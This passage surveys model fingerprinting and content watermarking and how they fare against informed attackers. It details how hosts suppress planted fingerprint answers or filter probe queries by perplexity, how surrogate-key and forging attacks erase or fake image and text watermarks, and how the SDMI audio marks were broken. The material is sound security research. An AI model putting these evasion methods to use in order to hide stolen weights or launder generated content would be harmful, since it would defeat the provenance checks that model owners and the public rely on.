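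The proof for text is narrower because it covers only thieves who change nothing but the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a thief who succeeded by other changes could use the new model to learn which biases to alter. This is doubtful because a bias makes a token more or less likely in every context, whereas fine-tuning can change the token's probability in one context and not in another, so there may be no set of biases that imitates the new model. The proof also assumes that the model chooses fairly evenly among plausible next tokens.

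### A different perturbation for every token

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, consider some of these assumptions too strong and hard to verify. They also add random amounts to the tokens' scores, but draw new amounts for every token the model writes. Each set consists of bell-curve noise, which is the key, plus a pattern that slightly raises or lowers the scores of k secretly chosen tokens.

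They rely on a gap between what is possible in principle and what is feasible. With unlimited computing power, someone could detect the faint pattern from roughly k·log d samples, where d is the size of the vocabulary. If a widely used conjecture in computer science is true, every efficient method needs about k² samples. The owner picks k so that the text contains fewer than k² samples. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, k could be 63. Ignoring constants, the text would then be long enough for a thief with unlimited computing power, who needs about 680 samples, but too short for one limited to efficient methods, who needs about 4,000.

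Statisticians usually regard such gaps as bad news, and using one as a defence is ingenious. Abdalla and Vershynin conclude that any bell curve an efficient thief can learn differs from the true distribution of scores by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard formula gives only about 0.2 for the separation they assume, which is still a real difference.

The thief may not need to learn the pattern at all. With ε at 0.5 and k at 63, the pattern changes the scores of 63 tokens by about 0.06 each, while the noise changes every score by about 0.5. The detector tests for the noise, so a thief who worked out the pattern perfectly and removed it would leave almost all of the mark in place.

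A fixed set of weights can't contain fresh noise for every token. Software has to add the noise as the model writes, and a thief who runs the weights with different software can leave it out. Adding noise this way could protect text from a service whose owner controls the software, but it doesn't identify stolen weights. Christ and colleagues put their mark in the weights for this reason.

### Controls that need less from a fingerprint

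If a thief with the weights can remove any fingerprint, an owner can try to keep anyone else from getting the weights in readable form. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways of letting people run a model on their own machines while the owner keeps control. The simplest adds a check to the software, so that the model answers only when the user presents a valid permission from the owner. A thief can find the check and delete it. Ordinary obfuscation makes the check harder to find, but the researchers expect a dedicated team to succeed eventually.

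They also prove that an indistinguishability obfuscator would solve this problem by merging the check with the model so thoroughly that no thief using an efficient algorithm could separate them. The obfuscator, which could also erase invisible marks, would therefore make some of those marks unnecessary. It is no more practical for protecting the check than for erasing marks.

Another option is encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The host runs an encrypted model and gets encrypted answers, which only the owner can read and release. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

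Secure hardware is far more practical. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. The owner sends encrypted weights, and the hardware decrypts them only inside the sealed area, after proving that it is running the approved program. When Cheng and colleagues wrote, only ordinary processors offered this commercially, but cloud companies have since started renting out graphics cards that do. If Mistral's early customer had received the model this way, it would have had no readable weights to leak.

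The owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, though, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws that let information out of sealed areas. Hardware also doesn't protect against a leak by the owner's staff or help with weights that are already public.

No control of this kind is absolute, because anyone who can buy enough answers can train an imitation on them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that owners have to limit the number of answers and rely partly on economic incentives. Their first version, OML 1.0, uses fingerprints to enforce such incentives. Hosts receive the weights only after they sign a licence and pay a deposit, and they must report every use of the model. Inspectors pose as customers and ask secret questions. A host that gives a planted answer without having reported the query loses its deposit.

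If a host fails to report a share α of its queries, the probability that n such questions all fail to detect it is (1 − α)^n. A host that hides 10% of its traffic would go undetected after 50 questions only about 0.5% of the time, assuming every question still produces its planted answer. If only 30% of questions still do so after fine-tuning, the host goes undetected about 22% of the time.

A fingerprint that can be partly removed can still make cheating unprofitable if the deposit is large enough. Suppose the host saves $100,000 by hiding 10% of its traffic. If the planted answers appear 30% of the time, inspectors catch the host 78% of the time, and a deposit of about $128,000 cancels the gain. If the host reduces the rate to 3%, inspectors catch it only 14% of the time, and the deposit has to be about $717,000. If the host removes the fingerprint completely, no deposit is large enough.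 Complete removal is a real danger, since Nasery and Contente, who both worked on OML, later helped break Chain & Hash, which relies on the same kind of planted pairs.

Deposits also work only on people who have agreed to pay them. A deposit might have made Mistral's customer more careful with its copy, but the strangers who downloaded miqu-1-70b had not agreed to pay one.

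## How model fingerprints fare against a host that knows the method

A dishonest host can evade detection by keeping a stolen model's fingerprint out of the replies the owner sees, even if the fingerprint remains in the model. In September 2025, Nasery, Contente and colleagues tried this on ten published schemes. Against nine of them, their best attack made at least 94% of the owner's questions fail to reveal the fingerprint, usually with little loss of quality.

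The host in this setting has the model's weights and knows everything about the fingerprinting method except the owner's random choices, but has no other model of equal quality that could write the replies instead. A host that does have such a model can evade the fingerprint more easily. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a host that runs several models, has each rate the others' replies, and sends the user the highest-rated reply, which is rarely the one the owner planted as a fingerprint.

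Nasery and colleagues used chat models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with about one billion and about eight billion parameters, and gave each 16 or 128 fingerprints. To measure utility, they ran the same attacks on models without fingerprints, averaged the scores on four benchmarks (instruction-following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia), and compared these averages with the same models' scores when not under attack.

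### Four weaknesses

Seven of the ten schemes train the model to give particular answers and then check for those answers more or less word for word. Training makes the planted answer by far the most likely start of a reply, as "rhubarb" is in the toy model. The host can't tell which questions the owner planted, but it can steer every reply away from the most likely opening. Ordinary replies mostly remain usable because there are many ways to begin a sentence.

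In one example, the owner used Chain & Hash to plant "Every" as the answer to a question about the thorny branches of a bougainvillea. Under attack, the model instead explained that the thorns were modified branches that protect the plant from herbivores, an answer a customer would probably have preferred.

Steering every reply does some harm, especially when the right reply is a single word. The host can avoid most of this harm by interfering only where the model's confidence is suspiciously high, because memorised answers tend to have unusually high confidence. This can still do harm, since the model also has high confidence in ordinary facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Of the four benchmarks, trivia was the most sensitive to longer attacks.

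An owner could try to avoid this overconfidence by training the pairs less thoroughly, but the earlier work on planting thousands of pairs found that a model forgets weakly learned pairs more easily when someone fine-tunes it on unrelated data. So the owner has to choose between a fingerprint that a hostile host can notice and one that a customer's ordinary fine-tuning may erase.

Some schemes start from an automatic search for strings of text that make this model, and no other, give a particular reply. The strings tend to be gibberish, with scraps of several alphabets run together. A host can pick them out with a small language model by computing the log-perplexity of each query,

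−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is the average surprise per token over a query of n tokens. For queries from one such scheme, RoFL, the values barely overlapped with those of real questions to chatbots. Refusing every query above a threshold blocked nearly all of the owner's questions at almost no cost to other users.

Fingerprints can also leave statistical traces in unrelated text. Nasery and colleagues found that a model with 4,096 planted pairs used some of the planted answer words much more often than an unmarked model did, even when it was not asked a planted question. This weakness is more serious for schemes whose fingerprint is itself a statistical pattern.

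### Results for the ten schemes

| Scheme | What the owner plants or finds | Weaknesses | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Requests to "decrypt" a random string, with a set reply | All four | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Odd questions with answers chosen by a hash | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Natural questions with plausible but uncommon answers | Exact matching, overconfidence, statistical traces | 100% |
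| Implicit Fingerprints | Natural requests with longer replies that encode a secret message | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
| FPEdit | Short phrases edited into the weights | Exact matching | 100% |
| EditMF | Invented facts about novels, edited into the weights | Exact matching | 94% |
| MergePrint | Strings found by search, then strengthened by training | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural queries | 100% |
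| RoFL | Strings found by search | Unnatural queries | 100% |
| ProFLingo | Prefixes that make the model get common knowledge wrong | Unnatural queries | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermarks | A statistical pattern in replies on one subject | Statistical traces | 65% |

These are the highest rates, and for planted answers they depend on how closely the owner requires the reply to match the planted answer. The strictest rule accepts only replies that begin with the planted answer. A looser rule accepts the answer anywhere in the reply, and the loosest requires only a keyword. If the owner had planted "The keeper should plant rhubarb", the reply "Rhubarb would do well there" would pass only the keyword rule.

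Against Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest attack defeated every check that required identical first tokens. Its success rate fell to 80% when the owner compared the opening text instead of the tokens, because the model often gave a variant spelling of the planted answer. It fell to 38% under the keyword rule, because the model often gave the answer later in the reply. A more elaborate attack, which guesses the planted keyword by comparing several possible replies to the same question, raised the rate under that rule to 87.5%. When the attacks also used the model's confidence, the best of them defeated every check even under the keyword rule and reduced utility by less than 5%.

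FPEdit and EditMF resisted the attack better. Their owners edit the weights directly instead of training the model on pairs, and for FPEdit this meant the model assigned the planted phrase a lower probability. When the owner accepted the phrase anywhere in the reply, the attack on FPEdit had a success rate of about 90% and reduced the model's utility by about 10%. For EditMF, the owner used four wordings of a question about who the protagonist of an invented novel was, and needed only one right answer. Under that rule, the attack suppressed nearly 95% of the facts in a small Qwen model but only about 70% of those in a Llama model.

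### What these rates mean for an owner

An attack's success rate is measured per question, but an owner judges a suspect model by its answers to the whole set. If an attack suppresses 70% of 16 invented facts, the stolen model still gives about five. An unrelated model is unlikely to give even one of them, so the owner of that Llama model would still have detected the theft.

Even an attack that suppresses most of the planted answers can still leave enough to identify the model. When the owner of a Chain & Hash fingerprint accepted the planted answer anywhere in the reply, one attack suppressed 95% of 128 answers, which left about six. If an innocent model matches one question in a thousand by accident, it will produce six or more matches about once in 200 million checks. If it matches one in a hundred, which is more plausible under the looser rule, it will do so about once in 500 checks,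 so an owner who loosens the rule has to measure accidental matches again. To be safe, a host has to suppress very close to 100% of the answers, and Nasery and colleagues did so for most of the schemes.

The tests also restricted the owner more than a real dispute would. The host interfered with no more than about the first 16 tokens of each reply, and the owner read at most 24, so a planted answer that appeared in the third sentence would not have counted. The models also always picked the most likely available token, so asking the same question again, as Russinovich and colleagues advise, would have produced the same reply. Most real services choose tokens partly at random, which gives an owner who repeats a question more chances to get the planted answer.

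### Why a secret key gives so little protection

Most of these attacks work without the key. A host can refuse gibberish or blunt suspiciously confident answers without knowing which questions the owner chose, because any other choice would have produced the same signs. In Shannon's account, secrecy comes from having many possible keys, but that doesn't help against an attack that works equally well on all of them.

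Hiding which published scheme they used gives an owner only limited protection, because a host can filter odd queries and suppress likely answers without knowing which fingerprint the model contains. Together, these two methods work against nine of the ten schemes. Filtering barely reduces the model's utility, and suppression usually reduces it by no more than about 6%, though the loss was about 10% against FPEdit. Nasery and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each scheme, so a host that didn't know the scheme would probably lose somewhat more utility.

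### Domain-specific watermarks

One of the attacks does learn part of the key. Its target is the scheme that Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, proposed as a replacement for memorised answers. They call the mark a watermark, though it identifies a model. It works like this:

1. At each point in a text, a secret key and the preceding token together select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green".
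2. A teacher copy of the model adds a bonus to the score of every green token. The usual bonus of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55.
3. The owner trains the model to imitate the teacher on text from one domain, such as French, and to imitate the unmarked original on everything else.
4. To check a suspect, the owner asks 1,000 questions in French and counts the green tokens in the replies.

If G of the L tokens are green, the owner computes

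z = (G − L/4) / √(3L/16),

which is close to zero on average for unmarked text and grows with the length of marked text. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected the fingerprint in every run after 25 common changes to the model or service, including the removal of half the weights. They also tried five changes aimed at this scheme, such as further training on French conversations and a paraphrasing tool built to remove this kind of watermark. Each reply then carried a weaker signal, but 1,000 replies were enough. They put the cost of the questions at about 20 cents.

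Nasery and colleagues trained a small Llama model to carry such a mark in answers about healthcare. They then had it continue common English words instead of asking it medical questions, and about 35% of the resulting texts tested positive at a threshold that only 1% of unmarked texts should reach. Gloaguen and colleagues had found the mark only in its intended domain, but their domain was French, which is easier to separate from ordinary English than medical English is. Because the healthcare mark also appeared in other text, Nasery and colleagues could learn many of the green tokens by comparing the marked model with another model that used the same vocabulary. They then made those tokens less likely, which brought 65% of the healthcare replies below the detection threshold and kept 92% of the model's utility.

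An owner could still detect the mark after this attack by pooling replies. In 200 tokens, an unmarked model produces about 50 green ones. The marked model's median test result corresponds to about 91 green tokens before the attack and 60 after it. An unmarked model produces 60 or more about one time in 20, so a single reply is weak evidence. But ten such replies would contain about 600 green tokens out of 2,000, and an unmarked model would produce at least that many only about once in eight million times. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would strengthen the owner's test, and consider this scheme more secure than memorised answers.

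Gloaguen and colleagues say that their scheme depends partly on hiding the domain, and that many queries on one subject might reveal it to the host, which could then block it. In effect the domain is a short second key. Choosing it from 1,000 languages and subjects is equivalent to choosing about two and a half hexadecimal digits. But a host that refuses every question in French loses its French-speaking customers, so it may decide to tolerate the fingerprint instead.

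The scheme also worsens the text honest users get by more than its first tests suggested. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) repeated the French experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and gave it creative-writing prompts. The model's accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%, but the perplexity of its text rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and an AI judge's average score fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10. Halving the bonus still left the perplexity more than twice as high as the unmarked model's, while a bonus of 1 made the mark too weak to detect reliably.

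Hwang and colleagues reasoned that an owner who pools replies doesn't need a mark in every word. Their version gives the bonus only to green tokens whose scores are close to the highest, so it favours words the model might well have chosen anyway. In two of their settings, perplexity rose by only 2% and 4%. They tested detection after changes an ordinary customer might make, such as different sampling and instructions, quantisation, pruning and further training in French. A host who knew the method would also know that the mark sits only where two words are almost equally good, and swapping those words should do very little harm to the text.

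### LLMPrint and three levels of knowledge

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested more directly what an attacker gains from knowing the method. Their scheme, LLMPrint, plants nothing in the model. It relies on 300 pairs of similar words, such as "apple" and "pear". For each pair, an automatic search looks for 20 tokens to put after the sentence "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", so that the model slightly prefers the first word to the second. If z₁ and z₂ are the model's scores for the two words, the search minimises

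−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + α|z₁ − z₂| + β · max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₁),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the sum covers every other token in the vocabulary. The first term rewards a preference for the first word, the second keeps that preference slight, and the third keeps other words from crowding out the pair. Hu and colleagues want a slight preference because an unrelated model is less likely to share it. At their setting of α = 0.5, the first two terms are smallest when the words are exactly tied.

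The owner then counts how many of the 300 preferences a suspect model shares and compares the count with the range found among 13 unrelated models. If the service returns only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times to see which word comes up more often, for 30,000 queries in all. Tested this way, LLMPrint recognised 94% of 90 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and flagged none of 373 versions of other models.

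Hu and colleagues tested three attacks on copies of Llama-3-8B that LLMPrint had recognised. Each attacker fine-tuned the copy to reverse its preferences between paired words. The best-informed attacker had the owner's prompts and word pairs. The second made up 300 pairs and searched for prompts, but used the owner's opening sentence and search settings. The third knew only the general approach and used different settings and a different opening sentence, "Randomly give me a word from your knowledge base".

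| What the attacker knows | Copies still recognised |
|---|---|
| The method, its settings and the key | 0% |
| The method and its settings, but not the key | 16.7% |
| Only the general approach | 96.7% |

When the attacker knew neither the key nor the details of the method, nearly all copies could still be identified, but only about one in six could be when the attacker knew the method and not the key. Hu and colleagues describe these results as strong robustness, and regard the attacker who knows the method as better informed than a real one would be. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, however, designers should expect an attacker who knows everything except the key.

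The rates match 5 and 29 copies out of 30, so the sample may have been small. Hu and colleagues report no utility scores for the attacked copies, some of which may have been too damaged to use. The third attacker differed from the second in both the opening sentence and the search settings, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered.

If the shared opening sentence was responsible, the owner could fix the problem simply by drawing a different opening at random for each prompt. The sentence is part of the method only because all 300 prompts share it. Random openings would be part of the secret key, and the owner could then publish the rest of the method. An attacker might respond by training against hundreds of openings at once, so the change would need its own test.

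It would also fix the more obvious problem that a host who knows the sentence can refuse every query containing it. Hu and colleagues tested only general-purpose filters. One filter, which blocked queries with higher perplexity than 99.9% of ordinary exam questions, stopped just 19% of the prompts. The rest still identified 92% of the fine-tuned copies.

Hiding the method helped LLMPrint far more than it would have helped against most of the attacks by Nasery and colleagues. The LLMPrint attacker makes an imitation of the fingerprint and trains the model against it, so a poor imitation removes the wrong preferences. A host that looks for gibberish or overconfidence doesn't need an imitation, because many fingerprinting methods show those signs.

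### Recommendations and the schemes that followed

Nasery and colleagues make four recommendations based on their results. The owner's questions should look like those of ordinary users. The fingerprint should not stand out in the model's output probabilities. The check should not depend on the model repeating memorised text. Fingerprints should be independent of each other, so that nobody can discover the pattern by prompting the model.

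The tests covered only chat models, not models that reason at length or use tools, and only fingerprints that an owner can check through queries. The utility scores may also understate how much the attacks damage the models, because a model can keep its benchmark scores while its open-ended text gets much worse, as Hwang and colleagues found with French creative writing.

Several newer schemes follow some of this advice. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) replace planted answers with private knowledge. They write more than 300 short narratives about two invented families and train the model on them. Later, they give a suspect model the first half of each narrative, score how closely its continuation matches the real second half, and compare the scores with those for texts the model never saw. The narratives read naturally, with a perplexity of about 15, compared with 86 for Chain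 & Hash questions and 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting.

KinGuard's reported success rates look better than they are. The rate is the probability that a text from the private set scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 50%, and a model without the fingerprint scored 55%. After fine-tuning on three public data sets, fingerprinted Llama-2 models scored 69%, 98% and 62%, the last only 7 points above the model without the fingerprint. Xu and colleagues compare these figures with the 0% that Chain & Hash scored after the same training, but that scheme's rate counts planted answers, so its baseline is 0% rather than 50%. They also tested model merging, missing characters in the prompt, and token forcing, an attack that feeds the model single tokens to see whether a planted reply comes out. They didn't try suppressing the model's most likely continuations, as Nasery and colleagues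 would have done.

Token forcing is a weak test of a scheme that has no fixed reply. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a model unlearn selected information and then checks the model's output probabilities. In the paper's comparison, token forcing exposed half of the Chain & Hash fingerprints. The paper lists 0% for ForgetMark "by construction", because there is no planted reply to find. A host who knew about ForgetMark would look for signs of unlearning instead.

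*SIF* (2026) hides a statistical signal in a model's natural-sounding answers about images. In its first test, the host blocks queries with a perplexity above 1,000 and replaces replies that differ too much from what it expects. That threshold is high enough that Chain & Hash questions would pass easily by KinGuard's measurements, although perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. A second test, which uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether an exchange is a fingerprint check, better represents a suspicious host.

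Not every new scheme follows the advice about matching. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses questions that mix languages, but it still tests whether the reply begins with the planted text, which was the easiest rule to defeat. It also assumes that the attacker may know a fingerprint is present but not what form it takes, whereas Nasery and colleagues designed their attacks for an attacker who does know the form.

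iSeal, from November 2025, does better on this point. Its check measures the similarity between the reply and the expected text, and error-correcting codes repair some of the changes a host might make. Xiong and colleagues report that it identified all 12 of their models under more than ten attacks. But its prompts come out of a scrambling network, so they are unlikely to pass for ordinary questions, and a host could try to filter them.

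TOPF avoids both problems by querying the suspect model with ordinary public prompts and planting nothing. Yang and colleagues also tested it on reasoning models, which Nasery and colleagues had left out. With false alarms held to 3%, it recognised between 89% and 93% of the derivatives of three such models. The derivatives included versions with new instructions, reworded inputs, further training, merging and quantisation. These tests cover a wide range of ordinary changes, but TOPF assumes that the attacker has no access to the owner's checking tools and so can't use them to test ways of evading detection.

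*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests its method against an attacker who knows the complete procedure. The method compares how two models process the same set of probe texts. The attacker assembled 200 probes and fine-tuned the stolen model to look different on them, and the similarity on those probes soon fell towards −1, the lowest possible score. According to the paper, the method still identified the model because the owner used private probes the attacker had not seen. Haobo Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they tested AttnDiff with fresh sentence pairs. However, both methods need access to the suspect model's weights.

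## What happened when image, audio and text watermarks became public

Developers have kept some content watermark designs secret, described others in part and published the rest in full. Attackers have worked on all of them, so the record shows roughly how much knowing the method helps them.

Model fingerprints are harder to protect than watermarks in two ways. A model thief has the weights and can change them, while someone attacking a watermark usually has only the marked text or picture. A company can also change its watermark key for future content, but the owner of a stolen model can't change the fingerprint in the stolen copy. Fingerprints also have two advantages. Their owner can ask a suspect service a thousand questions and pool the replies, whereas a watermark must be detectable in a single essay or image. Planted questions can also stay secret until the owner checks a suspect model,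 while a watermark gives attackers many samples made with the same key.

### The SDMI challenge of 2000

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, invited the public to break six copy-control technologies, four of which were audio watermarks. SDMI did not explain how the watermarks worked. For each one, it supplied a song without the mark, the same song with the mark, and a different marked song. Entrants had three weeks to remove the mark from the last song without spoiling the sound, and they could use an online "oracle" to check whether they had succeeded.

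Craver, McGregor and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Lines*, describe how they defeated all four:

- For technology A, they compared the two versions of the first song to see how marking had changed each frequency, and reversed the same changes in the other song.
- For technology B, they found narrow gaps in the marked song near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz and filled them with random values.
- For technology C, they found short bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz. Shifting the pitch by about a quarter-tone was enough to defeat the detector, and so was filtering out that frequency.
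- For technology F, they slightly stretched and squeezed the timing of the song, by at most 0.6 milliseconds.

The oracle accepted all of these attacks, although people disagreed about whether some had damaged the sound too much. SDMI's expert listeners approved the results for technology C.

Craver and colleagues then worked out most of technology A's design. It added faint echoes whose delays changed every fiftieth of a second, in a pattern that seemed to repeat after 16 changes. The pattern appeared to be the secret key. If each step combined two delays chosen from six, there were about 10^21 possible patterns, far too many to guess, but the researchers could see most of the pattern by comparing the marked song with the original. SDMI had withheld the method, but they also found a public patent that described much the same scheme.

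The challenge is good evidence that attackers can break a hidden design quickly, but the entrants had two advantages that a model thief may lack. They had the unmarked version of a marked song, which three of the four attacks relied on. They also had an oracle that told them whether a removal had worked, which a fingerprint's owner wouldn't tell a thief. Craver and colleagues point out that real pirates would have had more information than SDMI gave the entrants. Model thieves may not, unless the owner planted the fingerprint in a model whose unmarked version is public.

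Withholding information did stop the researchers in one case. Technology E, which was meant to stop people from compiling their own CDs, came with an oracle but no music, and they decided not to analyse it. They later heard hints that it might have been breakable too, but by then the oracle was offline.

SDMI also tried to keep the breaks secret. Craver and colleagues had given up a share of the prize money because winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The following April, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, SDMI's lawyer warned them in a letter that they could face legal action under US copyright law if they published their paper. Someone leaked the letter, and one of the websites that posted it also posted the whole paper.

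### Attacks trained on a substitute key

An attacker who knows the method can practise on keys of their own. Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They call the attacker's own key a surrogate key:

1. The attacker downloads an open image generator that is worse than the provider's, and follows the published procedure to make a key for it.
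2. The attacker uses this key to mark a large number of images.
3. If the published detector can't show which small changes to an image would weaken the mark, the attacker trains a neural network to read the mark instead.
4. The attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to produce images that look the same but in which the mark is unreadable.
5. The attacker runs the provider's images through this autoencoder, without ever querying the provider's detector.

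In mathematical terms, the attacker chooses the settings of an attack A to maximise

E[VERIFY(A(x), τ′) + Q(A(x), x)],

where x is a marked image and E means the average over keys τ′ that the provider might have drawn. VERIFY gives the probability that an apparent match with the key is a coincidence, so a high value means that the detector has found nothing. Q measures how similar the image looks before and after the attack.

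Lukas and colleagues attacked five watermarks for the image generator Stable Diffusion, with detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked images. In principle the attacker should average over many keys, but one was enough for the attack to work. Afterward, the detectors flagged between 0.8% and 6.3% of the marked images. Preparing each attack took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the images showed no visible damage.

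The attack worked mostly because the attacker knew the watermarking method. Blurring, cropping, rotating and ordinary compression left the marks detectable. Running images through the same autoencoder without training it on a surrogate key defeated only one of the five schemes. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that a company can prevent the surrogate-key attack by keeping its procedure secret, as they say Midjourney does, but only until someone leaks it.

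The researchers see the success of a single surrogate key as a sign of a design flaw, not a reason to keep the procedure secret, because the choice of key seems to have had little effect on where the mark went. Two of the five schemes better resisted another attack, which adds faint noise to each image. The researchers think this is because those two schemes vary more from key to key.

In WDM, one of those two schemes, each new key is a freshly trained network, like RIGA's extractor. An autoencoder trained against the attacker's own network still cut WDM's detection to 2%, so a network can be unique and yet make a poor key.

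### Image detectors with no separate key

Most recent image watermarks use one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) argues that such detectors have no real key. Once the detector is public, an attacker can calculate which tiny changes to an image will make the detector miss the mark, or can copy the mark onto other images.

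They compared two of these schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, a 2008 design used in the watermark-breaking contest BOWS-2. Broken Arrows reduces an image to 128 numbers by measuring it along secret directions. These numbers are the image's coordinates in a space that contains 50 secret cones. To mark an image, the owner alters it slightly to move it deep into the nearest cone. The detector checks whether an image lies inside any of the cones.

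Gesny and Giboulot marked 200 photographs with each scheme and set every detector to flag one unmarked image in a million. They measured damage in decibels, where an increase of 20 means the typical change to a pixel is ten times smaller. All the marks had a strength of 42 decibels, which is a typical change of about two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

An attacker with full knowledge of Videoseal or TrustMark could erase the mark with a change of about a quarter of one brightness step (around 60 decibels), an eighth of the change that had added it. For Broken Arrows, the researchers gave the attacker even the key, which Kerckhoffs's principle would have allowed them to withhold. Removing every mark still took a change of about two and a half brightness steps (around 40 decibels), slightly more than adding the mark had.

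The gap was smaller when attackers couldn't see inside the detector and could only get yes-or-no results from it, up to 2,000 times per image. They still had to change images marked with Broken Arrows about five times as much as images marked with the other watermarks. The learned detectors have weaknesses that an attacker can find by trial and error, so letting the public query a detector is risky even if its code stays private.

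Attackers with no access to the detector could not erase any of the three marks without visible damage. Broken Arrows was slightly weaker than Videoseal against these attacks, because networks that rebuild an image tend to discard the fine detail that carries the mark. The tests left out cropping and rotation, which the newer schemes usually handle.

The same danger applies to fingerprints that rely on a trained checking tool, such as RIGA's extractor or TOPF's encoder. If a thief obtains the tool, the owner has no separate key to protect the mark. An owner could avoid this with a design like Broken Arrows, which is still hard to defeat after everything about it has leaked.

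### Text watermarks and the choice of attack

An attacker may want to erase a text watermark to pass off a model's writing as human, or forge one to make it seem that the model wrote something it didn't. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who reads the published design and picks whichever attack is easier.

Most text watermarks combine a secret key with some feature of the text, called the context, to decide which tokens to favour next. If the context is the previous token, an attacker can collect marked text and count which words follow "the" more often than usual. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, turned such counting into a practical attack. According to Carmona and colleagues, the attacker learns enough from marked text alone to forge or erase the mark.

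Counting fails if the context is the previous four tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 such contexts and few recur. But changing any one of the four tokens makes the detector check for the wrong pattern, so paraphrasing erases much of the mark.

Carmona and colleagues tested eight existing schemes and their own, KeyedLex, on a small language model, OPT-1.3B. The table lists forgers who used the design separately from one who didn't need it, and who instead fine-tuned a copy of the model on 10,000 marked texts until the copy produced the mark itself. A forgery rate of 5% is no better than chance, since the detectors flag 5% of ordinary text.

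| Watermark | Context | Forged by imitation | Forged using the design | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Previous few tokens | 5% | 6% | 66% |
| DiPmark | Previous few tokens | 6% | 9% | 91% |
| KGW-4 | Previous few tokens | not run | 5% | 93% |
| KGW-1 | Previous token | 57% | 94% | 37% |
| SIR | Meaning of the text so far | 87% | 81% | 25% |
| Unigram | None (one fixed list) | 97% | 100% | 15% |
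| SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | not run | 96% | 100% |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | not run | 97% | 100% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 22% | 33% | 53% |

The last column gives the share of the detector's advantage over random guessing that the best attack removed. For SynthID-Text, that share was 66%, which means that a detector given one marked and one unmarked text would go from almost always identifying the marked one to identifying it about 67% of the time.

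All eight existing schemes failed against at least one kind of attack, but most would have failed even if their designs had been secret. The forger who ignored the design did about as well against SIR and Unigram as those who used it. A general-purpose paraphraser, designed without reference to the watermark, erased 57% of SynthID-Text's signal. A paraphraser trained to evade watermarks erased 66%, but it had been trained against Unigram rather than SynthID-Text. In the same test on a larger model, Mistral-7B, the general-purpose paraphraser did slightly better than the trained one.

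Knowing the design helped attackers more in two cases. It raised the success rate of forging KGW-1 from 57% to 94%, though only from 83% to 90% on Mistral-7B. Attackers who knew that SemStamp and k-SemStamp change their pattern once per sentence could also erase both marks completely by removing all the punctuation, while a general paraphraser left about half the signal. Readers would notice the missing punctuation, however, so an attacker would have to put it back without restoring the mark.

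A company may not be able to keep its watermark's design hidden. Carmona and colleagues cite research by Gloaguen, Jovanović and others showing that a few queries to a model can reveal what type of watermark it uses.

### KeyedLex

Carmona and colleagues designed KeyedLex on the assumption that everything except one secret number would be public. KeyedLex sorts sentences into four groups by their mix of nouns, verbs and other kinds of word. "The keeper planted rhubarb by the wall" and "The sailor bought oranges at the harbour" have the same mix, so they go in the same group. Each group has its own secret list of half the vocabulary. After writing a sentence, the model favours words from that sentence's group list in the next one.

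Paraphrasing usually changes words more than grammar. Even if the grammar changes, the detector can still find the mark, because it checks each sentence against all four lists and uses the previous sentence's grammar only as a hint. It also ignores the 40% of sentences that show the least sign of the mark, in case someone has rewritten them.

To test whether publishing the groups would help a forger, the researchers compared two forgers who knew the design. One worked out groups from 20 documents and succeeded 30% of the time. The other received the owner's actual groups and succeeded 33% of the time. With 600 forgeries in each test, that difference could easily be chance. Even a forger with all four secret lists succeeded only 56% of the time.

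Both forgers in this comparison knew how KeyedLex worked, so it shows only how much knowing the exact groups helped. On OPT-1.3B, the imitating forger, who used nothing about the design, succeeded 22% of the time, and knowing the design added about 11 percentage points to that. On Mistral-7B, knowing the design gave no advantage, since the imitating forger succeeded 56% of the time and the best informed one only 24%.

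Publishing KeyedLex's design does little harm, but the watermark is not especially secure. The best attacks removed about half its signal on OPT-1.3B. Its detector caught only 87.5% of unaltered marked texts while flagging 1% of ordinary ones, whereas SynthID-Text's detector caught all the unaltered marked texts.

### Framing another user

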